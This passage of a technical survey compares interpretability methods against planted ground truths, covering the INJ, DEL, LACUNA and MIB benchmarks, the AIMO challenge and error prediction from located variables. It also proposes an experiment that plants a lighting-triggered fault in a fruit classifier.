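| Method | How it scores a neuron | INJ recall, 1% planted | INJ recall, 0.1% planted | DEL, points lost on target | DEL, points lost on others |
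|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learns a nearly on-or-off mask that preserves the text | 34.3% | 48.5% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | Learns a mask with intermediate values | 37.0% | 48.3% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Zero-Out | Switches off one neuron at a time | 10.6% | 16.5% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up slopes between zero and the real activation | 11.6% | 18.0% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
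| Activations | Measures the size of the neuron's contribution | 7.8% | 21.6% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random | Chance | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All five methods did far better than chance. But since each selected as many neurons as the experimenters had planted, a recall of 48.5% also means that about half of the selected neurons were not planted ones. Hard Concrete's recall rose to 86.7% when it could select five times as many neurons.

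The two methods that learn a mask did best, probably because they consider many neurons together. Zero-Out tests every neuron by switching it off, but it found only a third as many of the responsible neurons as Hard Concrete did in the 0.1% test. It has the same weakness as patching one component at a time, because the effects of switching off individual neurons don't reliably predict the effect of switching off a group.

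Hard Concrete erased the target passage best but also did the most damage to other passages. In GPT2-XL, deleting one mailing address also made the model worse at reciting other addresses. The method may have selected the wrong neurons, or the model may store several addresses in the same neurons. DEL can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows where the model stores the addresses.

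### Confining personal records to known weights

LACUNA uses a form of planting closer to ordinary training. Boglioni and colleagues continued pretraining two language models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about 1,200 fictional people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the maskable weights (all weights except the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks). Text about a person updated only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text updated the whole model. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the maskable weights, neither model memorised enough of the records to be useful.

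Boglioni and colleagues tested unlearning methods, which try to remove particular information from a model. Three groups of weights hold records to forget and three hold records to keep. The researchers scored every weight by how an unlearning method changed it, then computed the AUROC for separating the forget groups' weights from all the others. They tried several scoring rules and reported the most favourable one for each method.

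AlphaEdit and MemFlex first choose which parts of the model to edit. SimNPO instead trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely. For comparison, OracleGrad is given the weights that hold the records to forget and may change only those. Its simple procedure makes the model worse at reciting the records to forget and better at reciting the ones to keep. The table gives results for email addresses in the smaller model. "Still recalled" is the share of tokens in the correct answer that the model still predicts.

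| Method | AUROC | Records to forget, still recalled | Records to keep, still recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

None of the three ordinary methods had an AUROC above 0.516 for any of the four kinds of personal data in either model. OracleGrad's AUROC was high by design, since it could not change the wrong weights, but it also removed the email addresses most completely and did less damage elsewhere. In the larger model, removing email addresses with SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad.

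Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the deleted records by training each model on questions about other fictional people and then asking for each record 200 times. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was just as resistant for phone and driving licence numbers, and in both models it removed phone numbers more completely than OracleGrad. Knowing which weights to change helped overall, but a method could do well on some records while changing weights almost at random.

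Part of OracleGrad's advantage may come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones. The three forget groups cover 15% of the maskable weights, so a fair control would apply the same procedure to a different random 15%. The comparison lacks this control, which matters because Chen and colleagues found that training randomly chosen weight matrices worked about as well as training those identified by localization.

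The ordinary methods' low AUROCs also depend on how LACUNA scatters the records. It spreads each group's weights across the whole network, so every layer and every large component holds about the same share of them. A method that correctly chose a component and then changed all of it would still score about 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues did check AlphaEdit and MemFlex within the components those methods edited, and found no improvement. With this layout, LACUNA can test whether a method finds individual weights, but not whether it finds the right layer. In preliminary tests, confining each group to whole attention heads and MLP neurons gave similar memorisation, and an answer key of that kind would suit methods that select components.

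### Faithfulness and its two areas

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), combines a test on a planted circuit with tests on ordinary language models. In the circuit track, a method scores each edge, or connection between two components. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit and replaces the activations passing along the other edges with those from a second input, such as the same sentence with different names.

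Let m be the margin between the answers that belong to the two inputs. The faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that the benchmark has replaced every component. If the margin is 4 for the whole model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, then f = 6/8 = 0.75. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit has the same margin as the whole model.

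Faithfulness depends on how many edges the circuit may contain, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and compute two areas from the resulting curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, and 0 is best.

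Suppose two methods have these results at three sizes, joined by straight lines:

| | f with no edges | f with half the edges | f with all edges | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

CPR ranks method A above method B because method A's half-sized circuit outperforms the model by leaving out edges that push towards the wrong answer. CMD ranks method B higher because its circuit behaves like the model. The edges that method A leaves out may be the ones that cause errors, so CMD is more useful for studying failures. Mueller and colleagues likewise recommend CMD for explaining everything a model does on a task, including undesirable behaviour.

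For the planted test, they used the InterpBench procedure to train a small transformer to choose the right name in a sentence. They know which edges are in its circuit, so they can report an AUROC for separating those edges from the rest. The table compares this AUROC with CMD for two ordinary models on the same task.

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
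| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, slopes averaged between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, slopes averaged between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Surprisingly, exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but an AUROC well below chance on the planted circuit, meaning that it tended to score edges outside the circuit higher than edges in it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing edges one at a time can miss their combined effect.

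By contrast, information flow routes, which compare activations without intervening, matched one of the best attribution methods on the planted circuit but did much worse on ordinary models. Measuring faithfulness can therefore rank methods differently from checking them against a known circuit. The AUROCs come from one small model, where random scores got 0.44 rather than the 0.5 expected by chance, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

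### Better scores and missing failures

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited other researchers to improve on MIB's results. According to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the edge scores from three forms of attribution patching and a method that learns which edges to remove. On the task of choosing names, this gave a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small and 1.88 for Qwen-2.5. The best figures that Mueller and colleagues had reported on the same private test set were 2.39 and 1.73. (Arad and colleagues list lower baselines, 2.30 and 1.63, which match MIB's other results table.)

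Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the training data, and achieved some of the lowest CMD scores. But its CMD on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best baseline. None of the entries has a score on the planted circuit, so the gains are in faithfulness, and it's unclear whether the new methods are better at finding the right edges.

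MIB's second track concerns causal variables, intermediate values a model might compute, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. A method outputs a candidate location for this value in the model. The benchmark replaces the value there with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and checks whether the answer changes from 42 to 32.

In the shared task, one team improved this kind of localisation by adding non-linear functions to the leading method. On Llama-3.1, average accuracy rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't use. A planted variable would help check for this, especially if the method were also tested on a model known not to contain that variable.

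The causal-variable track also leaves out every example where the model gets the original input or any of the replacements wrong. Gemma-2 answers 79% of the easy science questions correctly, so the benchmark drops at least 21% of them. A method could get a perfect score without explaining any of the model's errors. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension.

This filter makes sense for testing whether a model follows a proposed procedure, since a wrong answer shows that the model did something else. But it means that the track scores explanations of correct answers, and these explanations may not hold for mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues found that circuits that reproduced nearly all of a model's correct answers missed most of its mistakes.

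### A fault that only the new lamps trigger

Experimenters could test whether a method can locate a failure under distribution shift by planting a fault that appears only when the input shifts. The following procedure, which is a proposal and not a published experiment, uses the example of the checkout and its new lamps.

1. Train a classifier on photographs under both kinds of lamp until it does equally well on both. The planted fault will then account for nearly all of any later difference.
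2. Choose one layer at random, and don't tell the people who will run the localising methods.
3. Freeze every other layer. Train the chosen layer on old-lamp photographs with correct labels and on new-lamp photographs in which only the pears have a wrong label, "apple".
4. Stop when about 90% of new-lamp pears in held-out photographs come out as apples and accuracy on everything else is unchanged. Training to perfection might produce the tiny gradients seen in InterpBench.
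5. Make a sham copy by training the same layer of the original classifier for equally long on the same photographs, all correctly labelled. If a method also picks this layer in the sham copy, it may be detecting recent training and not the fault.
6. Repeat with other layers and other random seeds. In a network of 12 layers, guessing would be right once in 12.

A three-layer example shows how to verify the key. Let u be the evidence for "pear" over "apple", and let s be 0 under the old lamps and 1 under the new ones. Layer 1 outputs both numbers, layer 2 combines them into the margin u + ws, and layer 3 passes the margin on. The original model has w = 0. The experimenters plant the fault by changing w to −3, so a pear with u = 2 still has a margin of 2 under the old lamps but has a margin of −1 under the new ones. They then try three ways of correcting the model's answer for that pear under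 the new lamps.

| Attempted correction | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy back the layer's original weights | Margin stays at −1 | Margin returns to 2 | Margin stays at −1 |
| Restore the layer's whole output from the old-lamp photograph | Margin returns to 2 | Margin returns to 2 | Margin returns to 2 |
| Retrain only this layer | Can repair the model | Can repair the model | Cannot repair it for all inputs |

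Copying back the weights of layer 2 is bound to work because nothing else changed, so it checks only that the experimenters recorded the right layer. Restoring whole outputs doesn't distinguish between the layers. A finer patch is more informative because restoring only s in the output of layer 1 corrects the answer, while restoring only u has no effect.

Retraining shows that layer 1 is also an acceptable answer, because it can learn to stop passing on s, even though nobody planted anything there. Layer 3 receives only the margin, and a margin of −1 might come from a new-lamp pear with u = 2 or an old-lamp apple with u = −1, so it can't correct the pear without misclassifying the apple.

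The key should therefore record the planted layer (2), the layers where a repair is possible (1 and 2) and the signal that triggers the fault (s). A method for finding faulty weights should return layer 2, while a method for finding where to repair the model could return layer 1 or layer 2. In a real network, experimenters would find the possible repairs by retraining each layer in turn. They could also adapt the two InterpBench tests, using photographs taken under both kinds of lamp. Swapping the trigger signal between two photographs of the same pear should move the error from one to the other, and swapping activations outside the planted pathway should leave the error where it was.

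### Planted and natural faults

Some evidence suggests that results on planted cases carry over to natural ones. INJ used planted sentences and DEL used text that models had memorised on their own, yet the two gave similar rankings, with the mask-learning methods ahead in both. The rankings weren't identical and covered only five methods, but the two benchmarks probably measure related abilities.

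However, natural memories are probably more spread out. In GPT2-XL, switching off a fixed number of neurons erased a memorised passage more effectively when the neurons were spread over many layers than when they were all in one. The exception was a very early layer, where switching them off also damaged other passages. LACUNA's models also memorised fewer records when training could use only 5% of the weights than when it could use all of them. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memory in ordinary models may not be very localised.

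A concentrated fault may be easier to find. Hard Concrete's recall on Pythia-2.8B was 48.5% for sentences planted in 0.1% of the neurons and 34.3% for those planted in 1%, even though it could select more neurons in the second case. Scores on planted faults could therefore be too optimistic. They could also be too pessimistic for gradient-based methods, if planting makes the gradients unusually small. Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a test that a method must pass before anyone trusts it on a large model, but a gradient-based method's failure there isn't conclusive, because small gradients could have caused it.

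Faults also differ in how they arise. In the proposed experiment, the model learns a wrong rule about pears under new lamps, and removing the rule repairs the model. This fault resembles a backdoor, or a shortcut that a model learned from its training data. A classifier that has never seen the new lamps may instead fail because it never learned to allow for yellow light. In that case, no weights contain a wrong rule that an engineer could remove.

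A variation on the procedure would come closer to this second kind of failure. The experimenters could start again with a classifier that works under both lamps and train one layer on only old-lamp photographs, all correctly labelled, until the classifier became worse under the new lamps. If this didn't cause enough forgetting, they could reset the layer to random weights before training it. They would still know which layer was responsible, but the fault would be a missing ability instead of a planted wrong rule. A localising method that found both kinds of fault would be more credible on natural failures than one that found only the wrong rule.

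## Comparing detectors and localising methods on the same task

With planted faults, experimenters could compare a detector and a localising method directly, because they could check both whether a method flagged a wrong answer and whether it identified the faulty layer. The closest published comparisons use ordinary language models, where nobody knows the faulty layer. They test whether knowing how a model works helps to predict which of its answers are wrong.

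### Predicting errors from a located variable

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to tell whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered correctly. Confidence scores use the probabilities of the output tokens. Ordinary probes are trained on the model's activations for answers labelled right or wrong. The third method uses a location in the model that interventions had shown stores a value needed for the task.

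One of their tasks is about names. Given "Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a pear to", the model should answer "Anna", the name that appears only once. In the procedure that the researchers assume, the model first works out whether the answer is the first or the second name, then copies the name in that position. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether a new prompt has produced a usable value for the position:

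1. Find where the model keeps the position. Using pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly, search for the part of the activations that changes the answer as expected when copied from one prompt to the other. For this task, it lies in layers 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name.
2. Run the new prompt and save that part of its activations.
3. Copy it into a prompt whose answer is known to be right, such as one where Tom and Sue are at the shop and Tom gives something away. The model normally answers "Sue".
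4. Check the answer. The model answered "Anna" to the new prompt, which is the first name, so the answer here should change from "Sue" to "Tom".
5. Repeat with other verified prompts. The score is the share of them that give the expected answer.

If the rows of Q are the directions that hold the position, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_verified − QᵀQ h_verified + QᵀQ h_new.

Suppose there are two neurons and only the second holds the position. With h_verified = (3, 1) and h_new = (5, −1), the patched activation is (3, −1). The rest of the verified prompt stays as it was.

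A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way, such as by guessing. But if the model computes the wrong position and then follows it consistently, its wrong answer can still score high. Huang and colleagues allow the expected position to come from either the model's answer or the prompt. Taking it from the prompt would reveal such errors, but it would also give the method the correct answer, which confidence scores are computed without.

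The OOD tests altered each of five tasks in two ways that made the model less accurate, and used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC of the best published version of the confidence score and of counterfactual simulation on one alteration of each task.

| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe, last token of prompt | Probe, located variable | Counterfactual simulation |
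|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Which name appears once? Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? Examples all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Refusing questions about Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

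Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten altered settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement in AUROC of 13.84% over earlier methods. The two probe columns show how much location alone matters. Moving the probe to the located variable raised AUROC from 0.607 to 0.806 for Chinese names. It made almost no difference in the last two rows, where the located variable is at the last token anyway.

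Simulation's advantage over confidence also depends on the size of the shift. When the example cities were all in Vietnam, the model's accuracy at naming countries fell only from 90% to 89%, and the two methods nearly tied, at 0.933 for confidence and 0.932 for simulation. When the examples came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence scored 0.739, compared with 0.931 for simulation.

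On MMLU, locating a variable helped little. With ordinary questions, confidence had an AUROC of 0.810 and simulation 0.785. With the misleading option, simulation's AUROC was only 0.04 higher than confidence's. MMLU covers subjects from law to algebra that share little except the multiple-choice format, so the located variable represents only which option the model picks. A supermarket's classifier may be similar, since nobody has a step-by-step account of how it tells a pear from an apple.

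A location in the model that controls its answer isn't always good for predicting its errors. Huang and colleagues found that control and error prediction usually improved together, but some early-layer locations had strong control and predicted errors under shift poorly. They suggest the model computes these early values easily whether or not its final answer is right. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that judge computer code. Changing a model's verdict by intervening on some of its activations shows that those activations control the verdict, but not that it is correct.

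Huang and colleagues also chose each location in advance, using only correct answers, and used it for every prompt. A low score for Chinese names means the position did not reach layers 9 to 12 in its usual form. The cause could be in any earlier layer, or the model could have solved the task in another way.

### Errors in step-by-step reasoning

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) compared energy, MSP and other methods on the different task of finding incorrect steps in a model's written reasoning. They replaced each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, a substitute that imitates the MLP using a small number of active features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. For each reasoning step, they drew a graph of how strongly the features influenced one another and the output. They trained a classifier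 to recognise incorrect steps from properties of the graph, such as how many features were active.

In the table, FPR95 is the share of correct steps flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of incorrect ones. GSM8K is a set of primary-school word problems. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Arithmetic, AUROC | Arithmetic, FPR95 | GSM8K, AUROC | GSM8K, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.9 | 85.0 | 54.9 | 91.9 |
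| Energy | 76.5 | 73.9 | 62.6 | 86.3 |
| Linear probe | 54.2 | 91.9 | 55.9 | 90.3 |
| Graph classifier | 92.5 | 37.1 | 70.2 | 79.6 |

The graph classifier did best when its training and test problems were of the same kind. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on one of three kinds of problem and tested it on each of the other two, it did worse than the best simple detector in five of the six tests. After training on arithmetic, for example, its AUROC on GSM8K was 57.0%, below the 62.6% of energy, which needs no training. Training on all three kinds restored most of its performance, so the method seems to need examples of the errors it will face.

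Unlike a single energy score, the graph can suggest what to change. When the model evaluated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph contained an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. After the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and got the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Two repairs are not enough to estimate how often the graph points to the right feature, and both were made on the version of the model with transcoders. Zhao and colleagues think the method requires too much computation for practical use as a verifier.

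### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict which correct answers are fragile. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) supplies problems and models. Each entry is a program that receives a difficult mathematics problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model would still succeed if the problem changed.

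The changes include new wording, new variable names, a different setting, irrelevant details and typos. Experts also make subtler edits. Some versions have no solution, which the model should recognise. In the published data, an answer counts as robust if no type of change lowers the model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and as fragile if at least one type lowers it by 25 points or more. The organisers leave cases in between unlabelled.

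Entries may use weights, activations and token probabilities. One track includes large models, and the other only models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The proposal called for 150 training problems and 30 secret test problems, or about 240 test cases across eight models. To discourage overfitting, it barred extra labelled data for the types of change in the test. However, entrants later reported that the organisers allowed additional labelled data.

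Before the competition, Štefánik and colleagues tested two baselines on one model. A probe on the last input token reached 58.4% accuracy (±7.5 points), and a classifier that used the model's uncertainty while reasoning reached 69.2% (±10.1 points). Guessing would give 50%, so the probe's lead over guessing was only slightly larger than its reported spread.

The probe's figure was also for its best-performing layer. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* that the probe's accuracy averaged 50.1% across layers and was 55.2% when they chose the layer on separate data.

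Their own entry predicts robustness from difficulty. Linear probes read a model's activations for a problem and estimate how long a reference model would reason about it, and the program predicts that the easier problems are robust. The probes learned from 497 problems without any robustness labels. These are the numbers of correct predictions:

| Method | Hidden validation, small models (14 cases) | Hidden validation, main track (21 cases) | Published labels, small models (34 cases) |
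|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer every time for each model | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Length of the problem's text | not reported | 12 | 24 |
| Difficulty probe | 10 | 14 | 28 |

The hidden sets are too small to support strong conclusions. On the main track, the probe changed two of the constant predictions and was right both times, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. It had no effect on 11 of the 21 cases because the model in those cases was too large to load. The published labels give stronger support, but Ishraq and colleagues had used them to decide that easy problems should count as robust. On a different set of mathematics problems, the relationship between easiness and robustness reversed, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.346.

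In all 20 pairs where two of the four small models had a label for the same problem, the labels agreed. In this small sample, fragility looks like a property of the problem, so a program could do well without learning anything about the particular model. Text length alone gave 24 correct predictions out of 34.

Ishraq and colleagues also tested whether the probe had found something that the model uses. They shifted the activations in one layer forwards and backwards along the probe's direction. The probe's readings in later layers changed, but the model reasoned for just as long as before. The shift may have been too small, and they tested only one layer of one model, but the result gives no reason to think that the probe's direction affects how long the model reasons.

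The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page lists a workshop for 11 December 2026. The challenge's final ranking will measure prediction, since an entry could predict every case correctly without naming a layer. Štefánik and colleagues state that recovering known parts of a model is not their goal.

### A protocol with three separate scores

The following protocol is a proposal, not a published experiment. It combines parts of these comparisons with the planted lamp fault described earlier, which makes a checkout classifier label pears under the new lamps as apples. Experimenters make copies of a 12-layer classifier and plant the fault in a single layer of each, so that every layer has the fault in the same number of copies. They also make sham copies with no fault.

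Every method receives the same copies and photographs and returns a score and a layer for each photograph. The experimenters then mark three things separately.

| Score | What it measures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of wrong answers flagged, when 5% of right answers are also flagged | MSP |
| Location | Share of all wrong answers that are flagged with the right layer | A random layer, and the layer named most often |
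| Repair | Wrong answers corrected by retraining only the named layer, minus right answers spoiled | A random layer with as many weights |

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates methods for localising, which it calls diagnosis, from methods for changing a model's behaviour. The distinction matters here because a method that identifies a layer other than the planted one fails at localising but may still succeed at repair.

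An ordinary detector returns no location, so it would automatically fail the localisation part of the comparison. To get a location from it, the experimenters can fit it separately at every layer and pick the layer with the highest standardised score. They standardise each layer's scores by subtracting the average score for right answers and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose a photograph has a distance of 12 in layer 3, where right answers average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and a distance of 5 in layer 7, where they average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The standardised scores are 1 and 3. If no other layer scores higher, the detector returns layer 7 and a score of 3.

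The threshold has to allow for choosing the highest of 12 layer scores. If each layer alone flagged 5% of correct answers and the layers were independent, at least one layer would flag 46% of them. The experimenters should therefore set the threshold using the highest score for each photograph.

The same calculation can also give a localising method a detection score. Attribution patching can estimate the effect of each of the 12 layers on the answer. Researchers can then standardise these effects, select the layer with the largest, and use that standardised effect as the detection score. Counterfactual simulation can also turn a location into a score, if the researchers know which intermediate value to look for.

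Detectors and localising methods should be compared using the same information. Activation patching often uses a matching photograph taken under the old lamps, which a shop wouldn't have. A detector could use one too, by subtracting the old photograph's score from the new one's. The fairest solution is to run the comparison twice, once with matching photographs for every method and once without them. The same applies to correct answers and labelled examples of failures.

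Repairs, like patches, need to be compared with the same change made to random parts of equal size. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that both a probe and the model relied on changed the model's answers substantially more than removing the same number of random features. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Without the control groups, both kinds of feature might have looked like good places to make a repair.

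**New kinds of shift.** The methods should be developed on faults triggered by new lamps and tested on faults with another trigger, such as scratched scanner glass. The choice of layer should be tested in the same way. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes at most layers did about equally well on familiar data, but probes at early and final layers became much worse under shift. Development results can also rank methods in the wrong order. In an earlier phase of the AIMO challenge, one of Ishraq and colleagues' scores had an AUROC of 0.867 in their own tests but got only 4 of 14 hidden cases right, while another that had failed their tests got 10 right.

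**Computing time and setup.** The results should include the computing time per photograph and the one-off work of setting up each method. Methods can differ greatly in the computation they need. For a language model that writes a ten-token answer, a confidence score takes ten forward passes, while counterfactual simulation with 20 verified prompts takes about 200. The AIMO challenge handles this with a time limit, which was 160 seconds per call in the final test.

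The experimenters should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole copies of the classifier, because the failures in one copy all come from a fault planted in the same layer. If all the failures came from a copy with a fault in layer 7, a method that always named layer 7 would get a perfect location score. For detection, the experimenters can compare two methods with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the methods disagree. The AIMO proposal also includes this test.

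### One hundred failures and twelve layers

Suppose the copies produce 1,000 right answers and 100 wrong ones, with the wrong answers spread evenly over the 12 layers where faults were planted. The experimenters set each method's threshold so that it flags 50 of the right answers. The detector flags 80 of the wrong answers but doesn't identify the layer, which can only be guessed. The localiser flags 60 and identifies the correct layer for 45 of them.

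| | Detector | Localiser |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Failures missed | 20 | 40 |
| Flagged with the right layer | about 7 | 45 |
| Right layer, as a share of flagged failures | 8% | 75% |
| False alarms | 50 | 50 |

The figure of about 7 is 80 divided by 12. If the supermarket wants staff to check doubtful fruit before the customer pays, the detector is better, because it catches 20 more mistakes for the same number of false alarms. If an engineer wants to know which layer to examine, the localiser is far better.

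Someone who wants both to catch mistakes and to locate them has to decide how much a location is worth. If catching a mistake is worth 1 and naming its layer is worth a further w, the detector is worth 80 + 6.7w and the localiser 60 + 45w, so the localiser is better when w is above about 0.52. A supermarket that can't retrain its classifier has no use for the location, so for it w is zero and the detector is better.

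The two methods can also work together, with the localiser examining only the photographs that the detector flags. If the localiser still identified the right layer three-quarters of the time, the pair would flag 80 failures and locate 60. That rate would need testing, because the failures that the localiser misses on its own may be the ones where no layer has a clear effect, and it would do worse on those.

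The sampling error depends on how much the methods overlap. Suppose both flag the same 50 failures, the detector alone flags 30 more, and the localiser alone flags 10 more. McNemar's test compares the 30 with the 10. If the methods were equally good and the failures independent, such an uneven split would be very unlikely. Also assuming independence, the localiser's 45 correct locations would have a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 55. With only 12 planted copies, the real uncertainty could be considerably greater.

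The result also depends on which layers count as correct answers and how the faults are distributed among layers. If retraining either of two layers could repair each fault, and the experimenters accepted both, guessing would be right for about 13 of the detector's 80 failures instead of 7. If 40 of the 100 faults were in the last layer, a detector that always named that layer could be right about 32 times without any information about individual photographs.

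### How the comparison can go wrong

Most of these mistakes leave a trace that the experimenters can look for.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The detector recognises the lamps, not the errors | It flags apples under the new lamps that the classifier named correctly |
| The localiser finds recent training, not the fault | It names the retrained layer in the sham copies as well |
| A method prefers one layer whatever the input | Its answers barely change when the planted layer does |
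| The location score counts only flagged failures | A method that flags ten easy cases and locates nine gets 90% |
| One method had extra information | Its lead disappears when nobody has matching photographs or correct answers |
| The labels depend on the input alone | A rule that ignores the model, such as text length, does almost as well |
| A probe is flexible enough to fit noise | It also scores well on the training data when the labels are shuffled |
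| The test data helped to choose the layer | The score falls when separate data determine the choice |

The first mistake is especially easy to make. If all the right answers in the test came from old-lamp photographs, a detector that responded only to yellow light could get an AUROC of 1. The right answers should therefore include plenty of new-lamp photographs, so that a detector can't identify the failures from the lighting alone.

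Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the activations contain none of the information it is supposed to read. The protocol uses shuffled labels to check for this. A probe that passes may still rely on a feature that accompanies the error without causing it, so the protocol scores repair separately.

Choosing the layer on the test data can make an uninformative probe look accurate. Suppose 12 layers contain no useful information, and an experimenter tests a probe at each one on 34 cases, half of them failures. Each probe has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. If the probes' errors were independent, the best of the 12 would average about 64%. Neighbouring layers usually make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it could still exceed the difference between two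 methods.
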